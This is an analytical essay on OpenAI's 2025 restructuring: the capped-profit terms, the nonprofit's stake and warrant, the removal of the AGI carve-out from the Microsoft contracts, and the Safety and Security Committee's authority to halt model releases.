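OpenAI agreed with Microsoft on lower multiples. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes the terms from a filing by Musk's lawyers.

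| Year | Microsoft's investment | Multiple | Maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | | $92 billion |

The figures Musk's lawyers picked are credible, even though the lawyers had reason to choose damaging ones, because they add up to a number from Microsoft itself. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave $92 billion as the "target redemption amount", the most Microsoft could collect before any increases.

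Some early claims were capped at the full 100 times the original contribution. The University of Michigan invested $20 million and had a target of $2 billion, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. The nonprofit had contributed intellectual property valued at $60.8 million, so the same multiple capped its own claim at $6.08 billion.

In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise investors' caps by 20% a year from 2025. The trial confirmed this for Microsoft, whose $92 billion target would grow by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it in full. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, pointed out that the target would more than double in less than four years. Even without inflation, a cap of 100 times an investment would rise to about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten.

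The 20 per cent annual increase worked like interest on an unpaid debt. The nonprofit would bear the cost because it was last to be paid. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target amounts. If the increase applied to every claim, OpenAI would have had to pay out more than $55 billion a year to stop that total from growing. OpenAI still makes a loss, so it is nowhere near paying that much.

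The 2019 cap was already much weaker by the time OpenAI abolished it. If we compare the original cap directly with the 2025 stock, we attribute the whole change to the restructuring, although part of it dates from 2023.

### The nonprofit's new stake

At closing, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole PBC. Earlier figures for the stake were lower. Not For Private Gain cites a January 2025 report that put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, and OpenAI announced a figure of $100 billion that September.

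Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion. The capped claim could have paid at most $92 billion, or $110 billion after one 20% increase in the cap. The new stake was already worth more than that maximum, and its value has no ceiling.

The nonprofit's percentage has since fallen while the value of its stake has risen. Not For Private Gain's estimate of 22.3% may be slightly too low, because OpenAI (2026) described the money it raised in March 2026 as "committed capital". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's contribution depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI has not yet issued the shares for that $35 billion, the nonprofit still owns about 23%. At the autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake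 of 22% to 23% is worth between $275 billion and $290 billion.

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth exists on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* pointed out. In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain compared this with the 5% of assets that a private foundation must spend annually, which would have been about $10 billion at the time. Even so, the group counts the ability to spend money sooner as a benefit of the restructuring. The nonprofit's old claim on OpenAI's profits would probably have produced nothing to spend yet, since the company has no profits to distribute.

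### The warrant

OpenAI and its critics describe the timing of the nonprofit's warrant differently. OpenAI says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years", while Not For Private Gain refers to a tenfold increase "within 15 years".

For example, if the share price were twelve times its starting level in 2033 but only eight times in 2040, the nonprofit could claim its shares in 2033 under the critics' wording and would get nothing under OpenAI's.

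OpenAI's wording is probably right, because OpenAI explains that the number of shares under the warrant depends on how far the price exceeds the set level "at expiration (15 years)", which would be in October 2040. But OpenAI has not published the warrant, which may contain exceptions, for example if someone buys the company earlier.

The share price has roughly doubled since closing, assuming OpenAI has issued new shares only in its two large funding rounds. To reach the trigger, it would have to rise almost fivefold from its current level by 2040, or about 12% a year. With today's number of shares, the PBC would then be worth about $5.9 trillion.

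OpenAI also says the stake and the warrant position the nonprofit to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. This is weak evidence of the warrant's size, because the nonprofit owned only about one percentage point less than Microsoft at closing and could overtake Microsoft with a small number of extra shares.

### When was the old claim worth more?

The answer depends on V, the total amount OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and K, the sum of everyone's capped claims.

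Under the old rule, the nonprofit received only about 2% of payouts until the total reached K. After that, it received every further dollar, or V − K. (Its own capped claim adds a little more, but never more than about 2% of K, so the calculation leaves it out above the cap.) Under the new rule, the nonprofit receives 0.26V, before dilution and without the warrant. The two are equal when:

V − K = 0.26V

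0.74V = K

V = K/0.74

If K is $1 trillion, the break-even point is about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit is better off with stock than with its old claim only if OpenAI pays out less than that. The table shows how the result changes with K.

| Sum of capped claims (K) | Break-even payout | Nonprofit's old share of $1 trillion | Nonprofit's old share of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $372 billion | $725 billion | $9.7 trillion |
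| $500 billion | $676 billion | $500 billion | $9.5 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $1.35 trillion | $20 billion | $9 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $20 billion | $8 trillion |

With a 26% stake, the nonprofit would receive $260 billion of a $1 trillion payout and $2.6 trillion of a $10 trillion payout. K therefore matters a great deal if OpenAI turns out to be worth around $1 trillion, but hardly at all if it is worth $10 trillion.

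Diluting the stake to 22% lowers the break-even point slightly, to K/0.78. But new investment would have hurt the nonprofit under the old rule too, because each new investor's capped claim would have added to K.

OpenAI has not published K as it stood in October 2025. Schizer's $275 billion is the best starting point, although it is unclear from reports of his testimony whether the figure includes every employee's claim. One increase of 20% would have raised it to $330 billion. Investors then put in $26.6 billion in the 2024 and 2025 rounds with a right to reclaim it. Nobody has disclosed their caps, but caps of only twice their investment would have added $53 billion, bringing the total to $383 billion.

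If OpenAI had paid out its entire $500 billion value at closing, the nonprofit would have received $130 billion from its stock. Its old claim would have paid the same amount if K had been $370 billion, and more if K had been lower. On these rough assumptions, the exchange was close to even.

That calculation assumes OpenAI's value is certain, but uncertainty raises the average value of the old claim. Suppose K is $370 billion and OpenAI will pay out either $100 billion or $900 billion, with equal probability. The average payout is still $500 billion, and the new stake is still worth $130 billion on average. But the old claim would bring in $2 billion from the lower payout and $530 billion from the higher one, for an average of $266 billion.

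Like a stock option, the old claim became more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widened, because the nonprofit had little to lose if OpenAI did badly and would receive all the gains above a certain level. A company trying to build AGI has an unusually wide range of possible outcomes. With K at $1 trillion, a 2% chance of a $10 trillion payout would make the old claim worth more on average, even if OpenAI paid out only $500 billion in every other case.

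After ten annual increases of 20%, unpaid claims of $383 billion would reach about $2.4 trillion, and OpenAI would have to pay all of that before the nonprofit received its first dollar above the caps. The nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps would have gained value only if OpenAI's worth grew faster than the claims ahead of the nonprofit. So far OpenAI's worth has grown faster, with its valuation rising by 150% in about a year, though part of that increase is new money.

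The warrant could close some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If K is $1 trillion and OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit's 26% falls $6.4 trillion short of its old claim. The warrant would have to be worth another 64% of the company to make up the difference, and other investors are very unlikely to have agreed to that.

### Did the cap restrain investors?

A cap on profits can reduce investors' incentive to put profit ahead of the mission, as well as raise money for a charity. An investor who has already received the maximum gains nothing from further profit, so has no financial reason to push the company to harm the mission for more. Investors below the maximum have the same incentive to seek more profit as any stockholder, so the cap restrains only those who expect to reach it.

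Microsoft evidently did not find the cap very restrictive in 2019. According to the filing Heath quotes, its chief financial officer wrote in an internal email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The comparison presumably meant that $20 billion exceeded most public companies' market value. Also according to the filing, OpenAI agreed, at Microsoft's request, to leave the multiple of 20 out of its public announcement.

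Musk's lawyers also described direct commercial pressure from Microsoft. They wrote that its board approved a $2 billion investment in 2019 but that the company put in only $1 billion, hoping that the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Microsoft later told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. This is one side's account of the documents, and an investor may reasonably want evidence that a business can earn money before investing that much. But the account does not suggest that a capped investor behaved differently from an uncapped one.

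At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk about his earlier testimony that OpenAI was not violating its agreements to remain a nonprofit as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

OpenAI removed the caps in 2025, when it had become valuable enough for them to matter. Microsoft, its largest investor, received new stock that was worth more that day than the most it could have received under its old cap. Under the old structure, Microsoft would have had less to gain from further growth, so the cap might have begun to restrain it.

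The annual increases would have weakened that restraint, since many investors might never have reached a cap that rose 20% a year. But the increases would also have rewarded investors for being patient. A fixed maximum is worth less the longer an investor waits for it, so investors with fixed caps have a reason to demand early profits.

### Does the warrant reward speed?

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution, and that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models.

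The worry is more serious under the group's wording than under OpenAI's. If the nonprofit could claim its shares as soon as the price rose tenfold, it would benefit from OpenAI reaching that price sooner. If only the price in October 2040 counts, a six-month delay in 2027 would cost the nonprofit little, unless OpenAI permanently lost customers to a rival.

Even under OpenAI's wording, the warrant rewards taking risks. It pays nothing if the share price has risen ninefold by the deadline, and above tenfold it pays more the higher the price. Suppose that in the late 2030s OpenAI could choose between a safe plan that would leave the price at nine times its starting level and a gamble equally likely to leave it at fifteen times or three times. The nonprofit's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under either plan, but the warrant would make the gamble more attractive because it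 would pay out only if the gamble succeeded.

The nonprofit's old claim had similar faults. It also paid almost nothing unless OpenAI became hugely profitable, and after the 2023 change it penalised delay directly. If every cap rose by 20% a year, each year without profits could have added another $55 billion or more to the claims paid before the nonprofit's. That was probably a stronger incentive to hurry than a warrant tied to the share price in 2040.

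The nonprofit relies on its ordinary shares to pay for grants, so they may now influence it more than the warrant does. The mission-only rule bars safety committee members from approving a release to protect the shares' value, but they could still persuade themselves that a higher share price serves the mission by paying for more grants.

### Was the exchange fair?

OpenAI says independent financial advisers counseled the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general hired her own adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three main concerns. Neither she nor California's attorney general objected to the final terms.

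The attorneys general's acceptance is the best evidence for OpenAI's side, since they and their advisers could presumably examine the caps and the warrant, which the critics have never seen. But Delaware's announcement contains no valuation and does not mention what Moelis concluded. The attorneys general were also negotiating over control and safety, and may have accepted a lower price in return for concessions they considered more important.

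Obsolete rejected Altman's argument that competition had made the caps unnecessary. It replied that if OpenAI no longer expected trillion-dollar profits, the caps would have been irrelevant, and investors would not have pushed to remove them. The trial figures strengthen this reply. With capped claims of $275 billion, or even $383 billion, the caps could take effect if OpenAI was worth roughly what investors already thought, without it dominating the world economy.

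Public Citizen proposed a way to price the exchange in September 2025, when the offer stood at $100 billion. It argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between $500 billion and what OpenAI would be worth with the caps still in place. If the company had been worth $350 billion with caps, for example, the nonprofit would have been owed at least $150 billion.

This is a useful test of how much investors gained, but it is a poor minimum price. Part of the difference comes from new capital that OpenAI could raise only after removing the caps, and the nonprofit has no obvious right to all of that part. A fair minimum would be the value of what the nonprofit gave up, which could be higher or lower.

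The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took that approach and reached a much higher figure. Transformer reported his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he wrote that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion once those interests were counted. His title is exaggerated, but his estimate looks less extreme now that the trial figures are known. If K had still been $275 billion at closing, the nonprofit's old claim would have been about 46% of a $500 billion payout, even before allowing for uncertainty.

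Schizer testified that under the 2023 terms, Microsoft's capped claim was about 15 times the nonprofit's. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was worth that much more. "If it was, maybe they should have just done this without the nonprofit," he said. Nadella told Molo that Microsoft could have ended up with nothing, or with a loss.

Nadella has a point about the early money, which Microsoft invested when OpenAI had earned almost nothing. The later increases are harder to justify that way, because they raised the reward for a risk Microsoft had already agreed to take for less. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the 2023 deal also brought in $10 billion of new money, and that better terms on the old investments were part of what OpenAI gave in return.

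OpenAI called three experts to rebut Schizer. One of them, the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel, testified that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries and that a subsidiary larger than its parent was not exceptional, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. His testimony shows that OpenAI's basic structure was normal, but not that the nonprofit received a fair share of the profits. The judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The ruling did not set a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim on profits.

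Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, based on the financial projections OpenAI gave investors. The group thought this unlikely, and considered the exchange a loss for the public if they fell short.

But expected value may not be the right standard for a charity. A charity with $9 trillion would struggle to spend the last trillion as usefully as the first $100 billion, and money to protect society from AI may do far more good now than after the most dangerous systems exist. Taylor made a version of this argument when he emphasised resources "before AGI arrives", though it would be more persuasive if the nonprofit were spending faster.

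The argument also covers only what the nonprofit could do with the money, but the cap limited how much everyone else could receive. If K were $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, investors and employees would have received about $1 trillion under the old rule. Under the new one they would receive $7.4 trillion, less whatever the nonprofit gains from its warrant. In 2019 OpenAI said its goal was for most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", to benefit everyone. It may still achieve this through cheap and useful products, but if AGI makes OpenAI extraordinarily rich, most of the profits will now belong to stockholders other than the nonprofit.

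## Who controls artificial general intelligence once it exists?

OpenAI's original agreements with Microsoft covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the nonprofit's board decided a system was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it, and the nonprofit could choose what to do with it. OpenAI gave up most of this exclusion in October 2025 and apparently the rest in April 2026. Under the published terms, declaring AGI no longer changes what Microsoft may use or what OpenAI owes it.

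### Where the carve-out came from

OpenAI's founders discussed who should control AGI before the organisation existed. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk a lab whose technology "would be owned by the foundation", with five people deciding how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. His email is among the trial exhibits described in TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). During the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company, Musk's chief of staff, Shivon Zilis, told him that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

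These discussions concerned control by individuals, since OpenAI did not yet have a large commercial partner. The term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018 warned investors that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", but this warning was about returns. The March 2019 announcement of the capped-profit partnership did not reserve AGI for the nonprofit either.

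The first public sign of the carve-out seems to date from 22 July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In a post that day, OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Altman said in a statement carried by Fortune (2019) that AGI's economic benefits should be "widely distributed".

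The 36-page contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public at the 2026 trial. It defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

OpenAI first spelled out the nonprofit's role this clearly in Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) and, more fully, on its website, which VentureBeat quoted in November 2023. According to the website, the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft had, it said, agreed from the beginning to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". The 2019 reference to "pre-AGI technologies" supports this account with respect to the licence.

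### How the carve-out worked

The carve-out would have worked as follows:

1. OpenAI builds a system that might be AGI.
2. The nonprofit's board decides whether it meets the definition.
3. If the board decides that it does, Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms do not apply to that system.
4. The nonprofit decides whether to withhold the system, give it away or sell it. It could even license it to Microsoft on new terms.

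OpenAI's wording of the carve-out excluded only the AGI system from Microsoft's licence and left the licence in force for everything that came before. Microsoft could have gone on selling older models, although few customers might have wanted them once a much better one existed. Some accounts describe the carve-out more broadly, as cutting Microsoft off from all of OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft had extensive rights to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. When Microsoft received an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". According to TechYes, Altman replied in a private message that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products, but that OpenAI could still release its work itself.

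Microsoft's position also made the carve-out hard to apply. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI shared the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. A company with the weights and enough computers can run a model without its developer's help. The board would therefore have been wise to decide whether a system was AGI before OpenAI handed it over. Even then, OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and OpenAI did not explain on its website whether Microsoft would have had to keep supplying computers for a system that Microsoft could not sell.

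### The $100 billion definition

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI in terms of profit. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI "only when" it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* relayed the same report and called the AGI clause OpenAI's "escape hatch" from the partnership.

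If the report is accurate, the agreement greatly weakened the carve-out. The board could have used the original definition to exclude Microsoft from AGI before Microsoft had recovered any of its investment. The profit test would have delayed the nonprofit's exclusive control of AGI until OpenAI had technology capable of earning enough to pay its earliest investors in full, when exclusion would have put little of their return at risk.

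A system could also meet the original definition but fail the profit test. If there are many AGI companies, as Altman expects, competition could push prices too low for any one company's systems to earn $100 billion, even if those systems did most jobs better than people. A board worried about such a system would have had no contractual right to keep it from Microsoft.

The test depended on what the systems were able to earn, so the board might not have had to wait until they had earned it. But it would have needed a forecast, and Microsoft could have produced a lower one. The $100 billion figure may also have been rising. If it followed investors' entitlements, which were to grow by 20% a year from 2025, it would have reached about $173 billion after three years, before inflation.

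It is unclear what happened to the profit test after that. As reported, it could not have applied after the October 2025 recapitalization, because investors' profits were no longer capped. Transformer noted at the time that nobody had explained which definition would apply instead. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", but did not quote it.

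### The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement as part of the recapitalization. Microsoft (2025) published these terms concerning AGI:

- If OpenAI declares that it has achieved AGI, an independent expert panel must verify the declaration.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032. They now include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
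- Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.
- OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until the panel verifies AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period than before.
- Until AGI, Microsoft's rights to the technology remain exclusive, as does its right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

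The second of these terms ended the central part of the carve-out by letting Microsoft use AGI until the end of 2032, whatever the nonprofit's board concluded. A declaration of AGI still mattered, but mostly for money and Microsoft's exclusivity.

The terms also refer to a declaration "by OpenAI", whereas the earlier rule named the nonprofit's board. Unless the unpublished contract was more specific, the PBC's directors or executives might have been able to make the declaration. OpenAI's website still emphasises that the nonprofit controls the company, but no longer mentions reserving AGI for the nonprofit.

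The panel addressed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's board could previously have ended the company's revenue-share payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. Transformer put Microsoft's share at roughly 20%, which would be about $2 billion a quarter at OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called the board's power "a huge conflict of interest" and thought the panel gave the decision a better structure. But he asked who would sit on it and doubted that its members could define AGI when nobody else could.

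The panel could not prevent a late declaration, because it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. By October 2025, OpenAI probably had less financial reason to declare late than early, since waiting meant sharing more revenue. It could still have had a reason to delay if it was seeking Microsoft's help with something else, such as computing capacity.

### The April 2026 amendment

The October terms lasted six months, until 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that does not mention AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

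Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. The best evidence comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), which quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The same person said Microsoft would have access to a frontier model and a guaranteed revenue share without fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

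OpenAI wanted the change so that it could sell more widely. The Irish Times reported that the new terms would probably let OpenAI proceed with a $50 billion Amazon deal that Microsoft had considered suing over. Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*, citing The Information, put the cap on revenue-share payments at $38 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, a 20% share would come to a little over $37 billion between the amendment and the end of 2030. So if the cap counts only payments made after the amendment, it would save OpenAI money only if revenue kept growing.

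Microsoft's access to research methods no longer seems to depend on AGI either. OpenAI told the newspaper it had begun a "wind-down process" and would stop transferring its most advanced research, except what Microsoft needed to sell the models.

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in late July that the companies had revised their partnership "again". This is probably a late account of the April amendment, in which Microsoft had already given up its exclusive access, so there is no clear sign of a later change.

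A declaration of AGI could still affect OpenAI commercially through Amazon, part of whose investment is tied to a technological milestone. If that milestone is AGI or something close to it, a declaration would bring in money from a partner, whereas the original carve-out would have taken technology away from one.

### Keeping AGI off the market

Suppose the nonprofit's board concludes that a new system is AGI and wants to keep it off the market. The table shows what would probably happen under each set of terms, although most of the contracts are unpublished.

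| Terms | Who can use the system | Who is paid | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition (2019) | Only those the nonprofit chooses | Nobody, while the system is unsold | Microsoft, by disputing that it is AGI |
| Reported profit test (2023) | Microsoft too, unless the system could earn about $100 billion | Microsoft, if it sells the system under its licence | Microsoft, by disputing the profit forecast |
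| October 2025 | OpenAI; Microsoft too, unless the system stays internal and the panel verifies that it is AGI | Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's other revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The panel, Microsoft and the PBC's directors |
| April 2026 | OpenAI; Microsoft too if OpenAI releases the system | Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's other revenue through 2030, up to the cap | The PBC's directors, and Microsoft if it claims a right to the system |

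Under the original terms, the board could have excluded Microsoft and, as manager of the business, ordered the executives not to release the system. Microsoft would have had a strong reason to fight this in court. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had a minority shareholder who could object, unlike the Hershey Trust, a nonprofit that he said wholly owned its business. He said a sincere commitment to the mission could lead to a "big dispute".

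Under the October 2025 terms, models intended only for internal use count as research, and Microsoft's rights to research end when the panel verifies AGI. The board could therefore have kept an AGI system from Microsoft, but only if OpenAI declared AGI, the panel agreed and OpenAI did not sell the system to anyone. Otherwise Microsoft's rights to it would have lasted through 2030.

Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI could probably keep an unreleased system from Microsoft without declaring it AGI, since Microsoft does not need research on a product nobody is selling. But the nonprofit's board would have to persuade or replace the PBC's directors to withhold the system, unless its safety committee halted the release. Calling the system AGI would give the board no additional power.

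The loss of the carve-out would matter more if the board wanted to release AGI to some people but not others. Suppose it decided to provide the system free to public hospitals but withhold it from companies that might use it to dominate their industries. Under the original terms, it could have done this without giving Microsoft anything. Now, once OpenAI releases the system, Microsoft's licence appears to let it sell the same model to those companies until the end of 2032. The "safety guardrails" in the October 2025 terms might have limited dangerous uses, but probably not those that only harmed competition, and the April announcement does not mention guardrails.

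### Was the definition too vague?

The original definition leaves open how to measure "most" economically valuable work. A system might do every desk job better than people but be unable to nurse a patient or repair a roof. Whether it met that threshold would depend on whether the board counted jobs, hours or wages, and on whether it included physical work. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which makes it harder to decide when Microsoft's rights should end.

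Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to debating who on OpenAI's board should decide, telling VentureBeat that the debate would lend legitimacy to the claim that AGI is possible. Her objection is weaker against the contract than against OpenAI's publicity, because the carve-out would never apply if AGI never arrived.

A vague definition is less of a problem when the contract names who decides whether it has been met. In effect, this definition gave the nonprofit's board discretion to end Microsoft's access once OpenAI's technology became powerful enough, and the board could have used that discretion reasonably without resolving every borderline case. Casey found it unusual for a board to decide an operational matter like this but saw no legal obstacle. A precise definition would have been easier to defend in court, but it can also defeat the safeguard's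 purpose, as the reported profit test shows.

### Would the board have declared AGI at the right time?

The board had reasons to declare AGI both too early and too late. Declaring early would have freed OpenAI from a demanding partner and left it with the most valuable technology to sell. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, and might have lost both if the board cut Microsoft off. In November 2023 Altman told Nadella on stage that he was "excited for us to build AGI together", which suggests he wasn't planning to exclude Microsoft from the result.

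In the complaint for his first lawsuit, which HackerNoon reproduced, Musk accused OpenAI of delay. He noted that the board had made no finding of AGI and argued that this let Microsoft keep its access. He also suggested that a reported OpenAI system called Q* might already be AGI, but offered little evidence. His lawsuit still illustrates a weakness in the carve-out, because nobody outside the board had any clear way to make it decide.

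Siegler's criticism of the board's conflict of interest was fair, but the 2019 structure already partly addressed it. Because Microsoft was an investor, the rule on conflicts should have barred directors with financial stakes from voting on the declaration. The nonprofit would still have gained from excluding Microsoft, since it was entitled to profits above the caps, but it would have had to use that money for the mission. An independent panel that advised disinterested directors and could raise the question itself might have corrected most of the remaining bias without giving Microsoft a right to AGI.

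### Did a rule that nobody used matter?

OpenAI never declared AGI under its contract with Microsoft. The AGI carve-out still gave OpenAI bargaining power, because Microsoft accepted the loss of its exclusive licence partly to have the clause removed.

The nonprofit gave up a power over AGI, and in exchange OpenAI's business gained the freedom to sell through other cloud providers and a cap on its payments, which should help it attract investors. The nonprofit benefits as a stockholder, but no amount of stock replaces the power it gave up. Changing a commercial contract is also not among the six actions for which the PBC needs the nonprofit's approval.

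The timing also weakens the objection. Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the companies removed the clause about eight months before the event they wrote it for, so the fact that nobody had used it by then is poor evidence that nobody would have.

### Commerce as a means or an end

The strongest argument for the carve-out comes from OpenAI's own explanation of why it went into business. In July 2019 it wrote that building a product to cover its costs would mean "changing our focus", and that it would license technology instead. Sales would pay for the research, and the commercial arrangement with Microsoft would not extend to AGI. Altman still described the structure this way in October 2022, when he told Musk that OpenAI had needed both capital and a way to "give the AGI to humanity".

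Without the carve-out, AGI falls under the same commercial terms as OpenAI's other products. Microsoft will receive its revenue share and keep its licence for the same fixed terms whether OpenAI's models stagnate or outperform people at nearly everything. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the restructuring were already complaining that OpenAI had put shipping products ahead of safety. The end of the carve-out strengthens their argument, because it removed the only point at which the contracts required the nonprofit to consider whether OpenAI's commercial arrangements should continue on the same terms.

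The AGI carve-out did not bar OpenAI from selling AGI. The nonprofit's board could have declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI and then licensed it to the highest bidder, if the directors believed the mission needed the money. The carve-out would therefore have protected the public only if the board had used this freedom well. The wording on OpenAI's website applied specifically to Microsoft and did not explain whether profits from AGI would still have counted toward other investors' capped returns.

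The April terms also benefit the mission, because a non-exclusive licence makes OpenAI less dependent on one partner and lets more companies offer access to the same models. The licence also has a fixed end date, so Microsoft's rights to new technology should expire after 2032 even if OpenAI's directors are unwilling to confront the company. The nonprofit will have lost very little if AGI arrives in 2035, but if it arrives in 2027, Microsoft could have up to six years to sell it.

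## Who can stop an unsafe model from being released?

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair says it has formally asked for a delay twice. In OpenAI's best-known safety failure, however, the models caused damage during testing, before release. OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand.

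### Where the committee came from

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board managed the business and could order executives to withhold a model for any reason. It didn't need separate authority over safety, so the safeguards then did not include the committee. The board could stop a release only if it knew one was coming, but it reportedly learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, after several of its safety leaders had left. That July, Public Citizen complained in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation* that OpenAI had replaced its safety team with a group headed by Altman. The group was probably the committee in its earliest form. The nonprofit's board then set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024, with Zico Kolter as chair.

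The committee worked under the 2019 structure for the last thirteen months of that structure. Its actions then still matter because the 2025 agreements define part of its power by reference to earlier practice.

### Its powers on paper

The California Attorney General's memorandum contains these terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the PBC.
- It oversees and reviews safety and security practices across the whole group, in both developing and deploying models.
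- A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is to give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization".
- It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit release.
- Its chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the PBC. The chair can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information those directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety.

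The Delaware Department of Justice announced similar commitments and called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security.

The risk thresholds come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model is dangerously capable in areas such as cyberattacks or biology, and whether its safeguards are good enough.

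If the group decides that a new model falls below the threshold for biological weapons but the committee thinks the tests were too easy, the committee can demand harder tests or stop the release. The PBC's directors cannot object that the delay costs stockholders money, because they may consider only the mission on such questions. If the PBC released the model anyway, it would presumably break its contract with the nonprofit, which could sue, replace the PBC's directors, or both.

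The power to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because the thresholds can be out of date. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, despite promising a review at least once a year. The framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also left safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later update, which OpenAI had still not written when it gave Astra that rating for cyber capabilities. The group described Astra's safeguards as "improvised at the moment of need". Without a written standard for such a model, a lot depends on the committee's judgement.

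### Stronger and weaker than the old power

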